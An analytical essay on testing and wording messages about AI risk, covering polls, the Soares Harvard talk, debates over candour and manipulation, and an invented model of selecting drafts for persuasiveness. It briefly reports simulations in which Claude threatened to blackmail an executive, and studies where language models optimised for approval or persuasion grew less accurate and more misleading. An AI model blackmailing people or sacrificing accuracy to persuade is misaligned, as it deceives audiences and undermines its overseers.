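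In the first poll, 21 people went down and 7 went up. If each of those 28 had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 80 tries. The counterarguments are the most likely cause, but people weren't randomly assigned to see them, so some other difference between the polls may have contributed.

Without counterarguments, the typical argument raised the average estimate by "about 1.3%". AI Impacts doesn't say whether this means percentage points, but it almost certainly does, because the researchers turned each answer into a number and averaged the numbers. On that reading, the average rose from 24% to roughly 25.3%, which is a small effect. If the figure meant 1.3% of 24%, the rise would be even smaller, at about 0.3 points.

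The answer format probably mattered more than the arguments. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave much lower first estimates. Young suspects that seeing buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel more acceptable. Those with sliders changed their estimates more often, in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

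Buttons also complicate the average. The researchers counted each range as roughly its geometric mean, which for 5–25% is

√(5 × 25) ≈ 11%.

The 1–5% button counts as about 2%. If one person in seven switched from it to the higher button the second time and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 1.3 points.

### When expert opinion lowers the estimate

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. Grace found this interesting because people often cite experts in public to justify worrying about extinction.

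But the argument includes the claim that the median member of various expert groups often puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment between 0.4% and 5%. A reader who started at 24% and trusts experts should lower her estimate, so the argument may have scored worst because people understood it.

This is a problem for the campaigner choosing between two petition wordings. Wording A gave readers a figure they didn't know, the researchers' median of 5%, and a test that rewards rising estimates would count that against it.

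The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human problems getting out of control, such as people using AI to develop dangerous technologies. Arguments about AI systems with bad goals of their own did less well. A campaigner who mainly fears such systems might therefore lead with an argument she finds weaker. Somewhat reassuringly, the arguments that Grace and Young thought worst also did roughly worst with the public.

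### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people should say openly what they believe about AI risk. In March 2026, he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

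In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin compared the answers 89 people gave to a survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose among seven ranges, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move of only one range.

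People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Estimates rose here even though people heard objections, the opposite of what happened in the first AI Impacts poll. One plausible reason is that Soares could answer them, while in the poll the objections came last and nobody replied.

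The audience was also unusually worried before anyone spoke. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters asked about the same statement in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the results make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

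The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the occasion. People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel they ought to give a higher number, although the survey's anonymity would have reduced that pressure. The researchers could have asked the same questions before and after a science talk on another subject.

The differences by familiarity don't show whether people got good reasons, either. Sound and misleading arguments can both change a newcomer's mind more easily than that of someone who weighed them years ago. The fall among experts comes from two people.

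Sceptics of AI risk can also form their opinions after hearing only one side. In a larger survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

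The newcomers at Harvard also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest increase of any group. Kestin and Soares treat greater confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But it could equally be a warning sign, since specialists disagree widely on this question and a newcomer who has just learned of their disagreement might reasonably feel less sure.

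### Three minutes with one side

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson tested four one-sided texts on 100 Americans, 20 of whom were his friends and family. They spent an average of three minutes on the reading, the questions and the payment details combined.

The choice of answers helps explain why 79% said they were more concerned. There was one option for "less concerned", one for "no change" and three for degrees of "more concerned", so someone who ticked a box at random would report more concern 60% of the time. Wilson also had no earlier answers for comparison and no control group that read about something else.

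One of his four texts was about expert opinion, and 80% of the people who read it said they were more concerned, while none said they were less concerned. This does not necessarily contradict the AI Impacts result, because the two studies measured different things and used different texts. A reader who had never taken the subject seriously might learn that many researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster, lower her careless guess of 20% to 5%, and truthfully say that she is now more concerned.

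Wilson's text says that people who know more about AI generally worry more about catastrophe. An opponent could have improved it by pointing out that, in the survey of 111 experts, this depended on the kind of knowledge. Those who knew more about AI safety were more worried, but the most worried experts knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning.

The text with the highest score was a story in which AI companies gradually lose control of their systems, though the differences among the four could easily be due to chance. Partway through, two unnamed voices argue over whether to release a powerful new model. The one in favour gets the last word, but the story goes on to show a world run by AIs, which proves him wrong. Readers haven't heard the other side if a campaigner wrote both parts of the debate and its ending.

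### The same facts in different words

Wilson's texts differed in content as well as style, so they can't show how much wording matters by itself. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with anthropomorphic language, which describes software as though it were a person. Critics say such language makes people overestimate what AI can do, and perhaps how dangerous it is.

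The researchers gave 718 Americans articles about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. About half read versions with anthropomorphic language, and the rest read plainer versions. For example, the first group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

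Hou and colleagues looked at 13 outcomes, including whether people thought humans might lose control of AI. They used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the wording had an effect and that it had none. When they combined the data for both kinds of technology, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

They also tested whether any text could change opinions in one sitting. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of three published articles about the dangers of AI. One reported Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on leaving Google, and another described simulations in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, readers thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. Readers also had less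 confidence in safety testing, where the same ratio was about 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had changed their views about humans losing control of AI.

The change in confidence is less certain than that ratio suggests. People answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading. If the second set tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall no matter what people had read. The question about society avoids this problem because it was the same both times.

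The results suggest that the facts in a warning matter more than its verbs. The researchers didn't test this directly, because the Doomsday articles differed from the others in both subject and language. The experiment also doesn't rule out manipulation through other kinds of wording. A campaigner who replaces "5%" with "could" removes information, whereas Hou and colleagues tried to keep the information the same. A critic looking for manipulation should therefore pay more attention to what a warning leaves out than to whether it describes AI as "thinking".

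### When a gain disappears

Suppose a leaflet raises readers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 8 points, but by only 1 point when they also see the best objections. Most of the 8-point gain depended on readers not knowing the objections. This result is weak evidence that the leaflet gave them good reasons, because a good reason should still carry some weight once readers have seen the objections.

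Before the test, the campaigner could sincerely believe that she was informing people. If she sees that the gain disappears when readers also see the objections, and she prints the leaflet unchanged, she is relying on readers not knowing those objections. This is close to manipulation in John Zaller's sense, because better-informed readers would worry less.

A leaflet can pass such a test without containing every objection, and few people would read one that did. The campaigner can test a short leaflet by showing people the objections separately and checking whether the leaflet's effect lasts. Companies that promote AI could test their messages the same way. Teneo's text about hospitals won support from people who hadn't read anything about what might go wrong.

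A gain that remains after people hear objections is better evidence than one measured without them, but it isn't proof. People may stick to their first impression, or the speaker may be a better debater than his opponent. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections as a moderator, and a committed sceptic might have pressed them harder.

### Objections that mislead

Counterarguments can mislead people too. Under the argument from expert opinion, AI Impacts points out that none of the expert groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. This is a fair objection to relying on the experts' estimates, but it applies equally to low and high estimates, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the danger is small.

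An objection may also lower people's estimates whatever its content, because readers may take any list of counterarguments as a sign that the case is weak. A poor objection printed under a true claim about vaccines could have the same effect. A lower estimate would then show that people had doubts, but not that the doubts were reasonable.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a response. They admitted that this might "just" reverse the result again, but hoped it would cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection and leave people with a fuller understanding of the argument.

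Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to four versions. One would include an irrelevant objection, which would do the same job as Grace and Young's decoy about music. These invented results show what to look for:

| What people read | If the objections expose a real flaw | If any objection causes doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Argument alone | +8 points | +8 points |
| Argument and real objections | +1 | +1 |
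| Argument, real objections and replies | +1 | +7 |
| Argument and an irrelevant objection | +8 | +1 |

A test that only adds objections can't distinguish a bad argument from a suspicious audience, because the first two rows are the same in both cases and the difference appears in the last two. Real results would probably be messier, particularly if a clever reply won people back without answering the objection.

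A campaigner who writes the objections herself may choose weak ones without noticing, so she should ask people who disagree with her to supply their best. She could then put both sides through an accuracy filter. A survey with 400 people in each group would cost about $4,000 at the rate that Hewitt and colleagues assume. That sample might be enough to distinguish a gain of 8 points from a gain of 1, but the survey would need far more people if the argument alone raised estimates by only 1.3 points.

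## Nate Soares's case for saying what you believe

A campaigner could stop choosing messages by their test scores and tell people what she thinks. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, recommends this to everyone worried about AI, especially those who work on policy. He wrote the essay while his book with Yudkowsky was on pre-order and ends it by asking readers to help the book sell.

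Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem, in plain words. This needn't be rude. Someone can tell a senator what she thinks the evidence shows, say that he doesn't have to agree, and offer to work with him where their interests overlap. Soares's check is whether she has named the key issue and said how serious she thinks it is, not whether she has caused as much concern as she could.

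Soares argues that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will tend to treat the belief as shameful. He says speakers have no reason to be ashamed, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and much-cited researchers share the worry. Yet many people who fear superintelligence talk to officials about something milder, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect a better reception. Soares thinks they misjudge their audience, waste scarce meetings, leave officials unsure what they want, and sound "fishy", since listeners can often tell when someone is holding back.

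### Evidence from Washington

Soares's strongest example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might kill everyone, and that this could start in as little as three years.

The guests had underestimated this official. But the story doesn't show that blunt talk persuades someone who isn't already worried, because the official brought up extinction without hearing an argument for it.

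SB 1047, a California bill, would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters, some of them friends, to say much more plainly that AI threatened extinction. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters thought a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought the mild wording had failed, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance still talked about regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He adds that people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

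Soares admits that he and his friend each saw what they expected to see, so the episode couldn't settle their disagreement. One of his footnotes also makes his reading harder to accept, because it shows that Vance still worried about China after reading a frank account of the danger. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a story in which AI kills nearly everyone, when an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares still took this as a good sign, since Vance was at least discussing the real problem.

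The book provided newer evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book privately wouldn't endorse it in public.

Even if Soares had picked the seven people at random, strong praise from five of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison. A moderator of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where Soares also posted the essay, found his case only moderately convincing because it relied so heavily on how he had gathered the endorsements. The moderator wanted more research into which rhetoric works with which audience. One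 commenter, who wrote of "the endorsements we got", thought they would have been surprising even if only the best had been selected. The endorsements count against the idea that no serious person would praise so blunt a book, but they don't show that the bluntness earned the praise.

### Whether candour works and whether it is owed

Nearly all of this concerns what candour achieves. In the comments, Soares split his argument into smaller claims, and researchers could test most of them:

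| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Officials are often willing to discuss extinction | Letters about extinction win far fewer meetings than letters about biological weapons |
| Milder talk confuses listeners | Staff who hear only the milder version can still say what the group wants |
| Evasion costs credibility later | Officials don't mind when a group reveals its larger fear a year later |
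| People should say what they believe | No measurement of effects |

The existing tests don't settle the first three. In the Seismic test, extinction came last, but respondents compared short written messages and didn't talk with anyone. The Harvard audience became more worried after hearing Soares, but they had chosen to come.

Some of his allies also base their case on facts about persuasion. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI, while policy groups act as if the problem were persuading them. Alfour came up with a plan that ControlAI uses to raise the subject directly with institutions. If he is right, campaigners should focus less on which wording scores best and more on how many people they reach.

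*You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different practical argument. The Overton window is the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme. Some speakers say less than they believe, hoping to move the window gradually and say the rest later. The post argues that such plans depend on how people will respond to each other's reactions, which nobody can forecast. Its example is "Defund the Police", which some activists hoped would make smaller reforms look moderate. Instead, opponents attributed the slogan to every Democrat.

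This is a good argument against plans that stretch over years, but it is weaker against message testing, which measures people's first reactions instead of guessing at them. The example also doesn't show that sincerity protects speakers. As a commenter points out, some people who said "Defund the Police" may have meant exactly that, and opponents could use the slogan against them just as easily.

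The moral claim for candour is separate from the claim that candour works. Suppose that letters about biological weapons got twice as many meetings as letters about extinction, with no loss of trust later. Someone who favoured candour only because it works should switch to the letters about biological weapons, but someone who thinks she owes officials her real opinion should not. *Public intellectuals need to say what they actually believe* comes close to the second view. It quotes a writer's regret at "not telling my readers sooner what I told my family", and says that public intellectuals regularly tell audiences something fundamentally different from what they believe.

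Comparing what campaigners tell the public with what they tell their families is a useful test. If a campaigner tells her sister that AI will probably kill them both, but tells the public that it "poses challenges", the public has reason to complain, whichever sentence wins more signatures. She doesn't have to mention extinction in every conversation, and leaving it out of a meeting about hospital software misleads nobody. But when she asks an official for a law, he will assume that the reasons she gives are her main ones.

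### Obviousness and different audiences

Soares originally advised people to share their concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". A commenter, Buck, objected that many of these beliefs aren't obvious to the listener. He added that if speakers act as though they are, listeners may wonder whether they're being taken for idiots and may not feel free to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" Buck suggested saying plainly what you fear while signalling which parts you expect people to doubt.

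Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious, and he has since reworded the sentence. He had in mind people who argue among themselves about whether the chance of disaster is 25% or over 90%. When an official asks how bad things look, they sound hesitant, though both sides think it is reckless to build superintelligence while understanding so little about how it works. He wants them to start with what they are sure of.

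This helps people more if their view fits in a sentence. Another commenter, from the 25% camp, said he couldn't honestly declare that AI development "should stop" without explaining how, because some ways of stopping it could make the future much worse. He pointed to Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but didn't foresee what would replace it. Still, he agreed that he should say more often that he wished people weren't building such systems. Stating his position candidly would take several sentences, which would probably do badly in a MaxDiff survey.

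Soares's experience with officials may not carry over to other times and audiences. A commenter who had worked on a report for the American government met great resistance in 2023 to the words "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities). By 2025, this commenter thought, candour no longer had a downside in those circles. Soares's friend from SB 1047 also points out that success in 2025 doesn't prove that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

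One commenter wanted campaigners to begin with jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power when talking to the public. Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI replied that the group had tried something like this and failed. It had persuaded the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, and got no response. The person who replied, a former optimist, now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does. But PauseAI didn't send the artists a message about extinction for comparison, and they might have ignored that too.

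### Informing people and controlling their conclusions

An older LessWrong discussion gives the moral claim a clearer basis. One contributor believed that advanced AI would make efforts to stop global warming less valuable than people think, but was willing never to say so. Many listeners care deeply about the climate and would respond by dismissing advanced AI, and he thought it was more important for them to be right about AI than about global warming.

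Another contributor called this marketing. By the same reasoning, a Coke salesman should never mention that drinking Coke leaves less reason to drink Pepsi, in case loyal Pepsi drinkers turned against Coke. On this view, someone who intends to inform gives her audience material to think with, while someone who intends to persuade tries to control what they conclude. The person informing may still adapt her language so that people understand her. She shares her reasons partly because some readers will know things she doesn't and might show that she is wrong.

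The first contributor has a point, since a true statement can leave some people with less accurate beliefs overall. But he can know that his omission helps only if he is right about AI. If he is wrong, he has withheld something that might have helped a listener find the mistake.

Most campaigners want both to inform people and to win them over, so the distinction is hard to apply by asking about their intentions. It is easier to look at what a campaigner does with a relevant fact that lowers her message's score. Suppose she learns that including the researchers' median estimate of 5% in her petition reduces signatures. If she cuts the estimate for that reason, she is managing what readers conclude instead of letting them use it. This test differs from Michael Klenk's because she can care a great deal about showing people reasons and still hide the reasons against her position.

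### Treating society as an adversary

Candour also includes speakers being open about who they are and whom they work with. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong and a policy worker called OliviaJ discuss people in Washington who play down their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers.

OliviaJ has some sympathy with them. She had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk, and she finds that the idea takes a long time to explain. She is often tempted to mention it briefly and move on to nearer dangers that she also believes in. But she thinks talk of balancing "innovation and safety" has the wrong mood even when every word is true, because it doesn't sound like someone who fears that everyone might die.

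Habryka accepts that explaining extinction to a stranger is hard, but he objects to people who ask their friends to hide how they know one another. He thinks officials who discover a close-knit group with hidden influence will find it very hard to trust the group again. He adds that the public has had good reason to ask about these connections since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was linked to effective altruism and whose founder had lobbied successfully in Washington.

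A reply to the dialogue, *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re: how to talk in DC*, argues more generally that people who conceal their intentions treat society as an adversary, and that society will come to see them as an adversary too. It says they should instead tell others who they are and what they are aiming for, and stop thinking it is their job to convince anyone.

The last piece of advice is too strong for a campaigner, whose job is to convince people. The rest is more persuasive, but some concealment from real adversaries is justified. Habryka himself defends people who hid their plans from the Nazis, or who hide being gay from a hostile society. His condition is that the person hiding something must expect others to do something quite unreasonable if they find out. Having considered their worries and decided they are mistaken isn't enough. A parent might decline to sign a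 petition about chatbots if she learned that its organisers mainly fear extinction. That wouldn't be unreasonable, so by this standard the organisers should tell her.

### Softer wording with a duty of accuracy

Some people who favour gentler presentation accept much of this. *EA can sound less weird if we want it to*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends describing moderately bad outcomes before extreme ones. A speaker might begin with an AI system that does what it was asked in a harmful way, and only later mention one that destroys humanity while making paperclips. The post warns against the "motte-and-bailey" trick, in which a speaker makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged.

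Leading with the milder outcome can still change what listeners support. A commenter points out that someone worried about badly behaved recommendation software might want companies to keep a simpler backup system, such as one that shows posts by date. This could help with the software but would do little to prevent extinction. Similarly, a commenter on *AI safety doesn't have to be weird* tells people that companies are spending billions on powerful AI and don't know how to make it respect human values, but admits that this understates the danger. In the commenter's experience, mentioning superintelligence first starts an argument about whether AI will be smarter than the listener.

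Another reader of the post about sounding less weird proposes a stricter rule, that you shouldn't give people information you expect to move their beliefs in the wrong direction. This rules out statements that are true but misleading. It is hard to follow because a speaker often can't guess what listeners will infer. A comprehension test could help, in which the speaker asks readers of the gentle version how bad she thinks the danger is.

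Wording that people remember can also help them understand. Soares and Yudkowsky describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted", a short way of saying that developers train these systems without designing each part. A commenter on the post about the Overton window cites the phrase as an example of strategic language that no one needs to object to. If testing showed that the phrase was clearer than a technical account, that would count in its favour.

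### How candour can manipulate

A warning that hasn't been message-tested can still persuade people by means other than reasons. Soares claims that people take a threat more seriously when the speaker does. That response is partly sensible, because confidence is usually some evidence of what a speaker knows. But a confident speaker can be wrong, and someone who practises sounding confident because it moves people is influencing them through her manner rather than through reasons, even if she believes every word.

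His advice on citing authority carries a similar risk. He suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that the Nobel laureates and lab heads don't. The question can start a useful conversation if the speaker wants an answer, but it can also embarrass a listener into silence, and it leaves out that experts disagree widely. One commenter said he cared about the experts' arguments, not the number of experts, because he couldn't know their motives.

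Another commenter noticed that in nearly all of Soares's examples of courageous statements, people speak only for themselves, as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it". His examples of evasion include phrases such as "we can all agree", which put pressure on the listener to agree. Saying "I think" won't stop someone from being overconfident, but it shows people whose judgement they are hearing and leaves them free to reject it.

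The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is harder to judge. At least two commenters who supported Soares's call for honesty didn't believe its claim. If he and Yudkowsky do, the title isn't trickery by Robert Noggle's original standard, because they are telling readers something they think is true. By John Zaller's definition, it might still manipulate people who see only the cover or a poster, if learning how widely experts disagree would make them less worried. Those people see the book's conclusion without its argument.

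Soares also chooses some of his material for its effect. He asked his friend from SB 1047 which endorsements would most impress people in Washington, which is a message test with one respondent. That is fine if the endorsements are genuine and he doesn't present them as a fair sample of opinion.

A sincere statement can also be wrong. One commenter wanted to extend Soares's idea of courage to calling people who build advanced AI evil, and said nobody would take the warnings seriously otherwise. Others replied that a person can contribute to something terrible without being evil, and that using the word would make it harder to think clearly. The commenter clearly meant it, so a rule that only requires people to believe what they say would have allowed the accusation.

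## Does choosing words by their effect disrespect an audience's reasoning?

A campaigner who says only what she believes still has many ways to say it, and nothing in Soares's advice stops her from testing them. If choosing words for their effect is disrespectful in itself, she wrongs her readers even when the winning sentence is true and she means it. The alternative is that only some tests are disrespectful. The cases so far differ in ways that help to decide between these views:

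| Case | What varied | What counted as success | Accuracy and understanding | Could the audience see the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luntz's climate memo | "Climate change" or "global warming" | Focus group reactions | Luntz advised stressing doubt, though he thought the scientific debate was closing | No, until the memo leaked |
| Flu reminders | "Reserved for you" or "available" | Vaccinations in medical records | No mention of clinics setting doses aside | Yes |
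| Teneo | Five arguments for AI | Support for using more AI | No test of what readers understood | Yes, the texts plainly promote AI |
| Extinction Rebellion advertisements | Tone and picture | Clicks | The texts differed mainly in tone | Yes |
| Safe to Say | Successive drafts about AI companies' money | Reactions of simulated readers | The demand and some facts changed between drafts | Yes |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages on six themes | Picks as most or least compelling | Equal lengths, but no accuracy check described | Only if people found the paper |
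| Engagious | Evidence for catastrophe, and one complaint about AI | Dial scores and discussion | No check described | Mostly, since the script ends with its policies |
| AI Impacts | Ten arguments and a decoy | Change in estimated risk | Counterarguments in the first poll only | Yes |
| Batteux and colleagues | A confident or uncertain vaccine announcement | Trust and intention, before and after contrary news | Pilot with 50 people | Yes |

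Anyone who thinks testing is disrespectful in itself has to condemn the study by Batteux and colleagues, in the last row of the table, along with the example in the first row. Batteux and colleagues compared two wordings and measured how they affected people, much as a campaign would. But they wanted to know whether false confidence does harm, and they first tried their announcements on 50 people to check that the wording was understandable and believable. Most of the campaigners in the table looked only at whether people responded.

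Being open about the aim doesn't make up for misleading wording. Safe to Say openly supports AI regulation, but its rewrite can still leave readers with the wrong idea about who spent $175 million and why.

### What a persuasion test selects

An invented model shows what happens when a campaigner tests for persuasion and nobody checks accuracy. She writes twenty drafts. Each has some strength of reasons, R, which is how good a case it gives readers, and some overstatement, O. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neither predicts the other. The test score also includes luck, E, such as which people happened to take the survey, and luck varies just as much:

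score = R + O + E.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The best of twenty draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about

1.87 × 1.73 ≈ 3.23.

Reasons, overstatement and luck vary equally and count equally, so each accounts for a third of that, or about 1.08. A draft that scores 1.08 on both reasons and overstatement gives better reasons than 86% of drafts do, and also overstates more than 86% of them do.

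Better testing increases the overstatement. If the survey were large enough to eliminate luck, the winning draft would average 1.32 on both reasons and overstatement. If luck still affected the scores but a hundred drafts were tested instead of twenty, the winner would average 1.45 on both.

Now suppose a specialist first removes every draft with above-average overstatement. About ten remain, and they average −0.80 on overstatement. The more overstated of these still tend to score higher on the test, so the winner averages about −0.5. The campaigner has fewer drafts to choose from, but overstatement now varies less, so reasons count for more of the score. These two changes nearly cancel, and the winner still averages about 1.0 on reasons.

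The result also depends on how audiences respond to overstatement:

| Procedure and audience | Winner's reasons | Winner's overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| No filter; overstatement persuades as much as reasons do | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Accuracy filter first; same audience | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| No filter; overstatement persuades half as much | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| No filter; overstatement has no effect | 1.32 | 0 |
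| No filter; audience punishes overstatement | 1.08 | −1.08 |

The filter removes almost none of the reasons readers are given, but leaving luck aside, it lowers the persuasive force (R + O) of the campaigner's winning leaflet from about 2.2 to 0.5. Nearly all of the lost persuasion came from overstatement. Her test can't distinguish that from persuasion by reasons, so it will look to her as though the specialist ruined a good leaflet. This is a reason to have the filtering done by someone who never sees the scores.

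If audiences punish overstatement, as in the last row, testing removes it without the filter. Something like this may have happened with the conservatives who dismissed the future dangers in Engagious' first script as fearmongering. But people can punish only what sounds overstated to them. They may reject a true warning that sounds wild, or accept "Experts warn AI could wipe out humanity" without noticing that it leaves out the odds.

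Zero on these scales represents the average draft, so if every draft exaggerates, one that exaggerates less than average may still exaggerate a good deal. The model also assumes that the specialist judges overstatement perfectly, which nobody can do for claims about extinction. In real drafts, exaggeration and the quality of the reasons may not be independent. A writer with weak reasons may be more tempted to exaggerate, in which case choosing drafts with good reasons would itself remove some of the exaggeration.

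### Evidence from language models

Studies of AI persuasion come fairly close to this invented test, because researchers can have language models write many drafts and then check the claims. Before the petition study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about politics with 76,977 British adults (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). In some conversations, a second model compared at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

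When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive, which counts against the idea that false claims did the persuading. Persuasiveness was instead associated with the number of checkable claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 such claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

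Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal, and false claims persuade as well as true ones, an accuracy filter that removed the six or seven false claims from a conversation would reduce the persuasive effect by only about 2 points, from about 16 to about 14.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts preferred by simulated audiences. Although they told the models to stay truthful, misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. Real people also preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

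El and Zou report that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6% in one case, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Both ways of describing the rise are accurate, but the percentage increase sounds much worse. In the tenth comparison, disinformation fell from 7.8% of posts to 5.5% while the posts became more popular. Selecting for approval therefore often, but not necessarily, favours misleading messages.

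### Methods that serve either side

*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives a more general reason for distrusting persuasion tests. Alexander calls a method of winning a conflict symmetric if it works as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. Violence, for example, is symmetric because bad people can punch as hard as good people.

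Documentaries are symmetric too. A health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man with cancer from asbestos whose life was saved by research the company paid for. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects the films to be equally convincing whatever the facts are. People who rely on symmetric methods will win about half the time, by luck, but logical argument, done properly, can prove only true things.

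Message testing looks symmetric, since Teneo tests arguments for AI and Engagious tried out scripts for both sides. Alexander warns against mistaking symmetric methods for "a long-term solution", but he doesn't say people should give them up, because their opponents will go on using them.

A method of persuasion isn't disrespectful just because it works equally well for true and false claims. A microphone helps liars as much as honest speakers, and using one doesn't insult the audience. Alexander's argument shows that public debate won't reliably move towards the truth if everyone tests messages for persuasiveness, which is a separate objection from disrespect.

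Even that complaint needs a qualification. Suppose one side in the twenty-draft model is right, so its drafts average one standard deviation higher on reasons. Its winning draft will then score a full point higher than the other side's, which gives the truth some advantage. The other side can cancel that advantage by exaggerating by one standard deviation more, but it mostly can't do this if the same specialist holds both sides to the same limit on overstatement.

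A campaigner can also use tests to find what people misunderstand. *Factors Influencing COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance in High Income Countries* notes that specialists in risk communication recommend such research into people's views before writing messages. Testing for this purpose seems to favour the truth, because better understanding helps a speaker whose case is true and hurts one whose case depends on a mistake.

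However, a tobacco company could use the same comprehension questions to find and print the true sentence that misleads the most smokers. Comprehension testing helps an audience understand the truth only if the speaker corrects the misreadings that help her as well as those that hurt her. If she published the results, other people could check whether she had corrected both.

One of Alexander's examples suggests a stricter method. Two teams of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether fact-checking makes people cling to false beliefs. The four researchers then designed a larger study together and found that it usually doesn't. A campaign group and an AI company could similarly give up their preferred leaflets and agree on one page about AI risk, leaving out anything either thought misleading. They could then test which arrangement of the page people understood best.

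### Many tested messages together

One exaggerated email does little damage, but people receive many. After the 2020 American election, Blue State, the agency that worked on the Seismic test, described how Donald Trump's campaign had sent its supporters an average of 17 emails a day in October, and 27 on the last day of the month. The emails promised to match donations at 200% early in the year and at 1,000% by the eve of the election. Blue State thinks the matching money was almost certainly not real, and that the promises grew because smaller ones had stopped working.

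Trump's campaign was an extreme case of a common practice. According to Blue State's account, *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* examines more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations in the same election cycle and finds that most senders used deception or clickbait at least occasionally.

Senders have little reason to stop using misleading subject lines, because they share their readers. Suppose that 50 groups write to the same people. A misleading subject line gets its sender 100 extra readers but makes people warier, so every group, including the sender, later loses 5 readers. The sender still has a net gain of 95, so each group does it. After all 50 have done so, each has gained 100 readers and lost 250. These numbers are invented, but Blue State describes the same mechanism when it says that tired donors blame fundraising emails in general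 rather than the worst sender.

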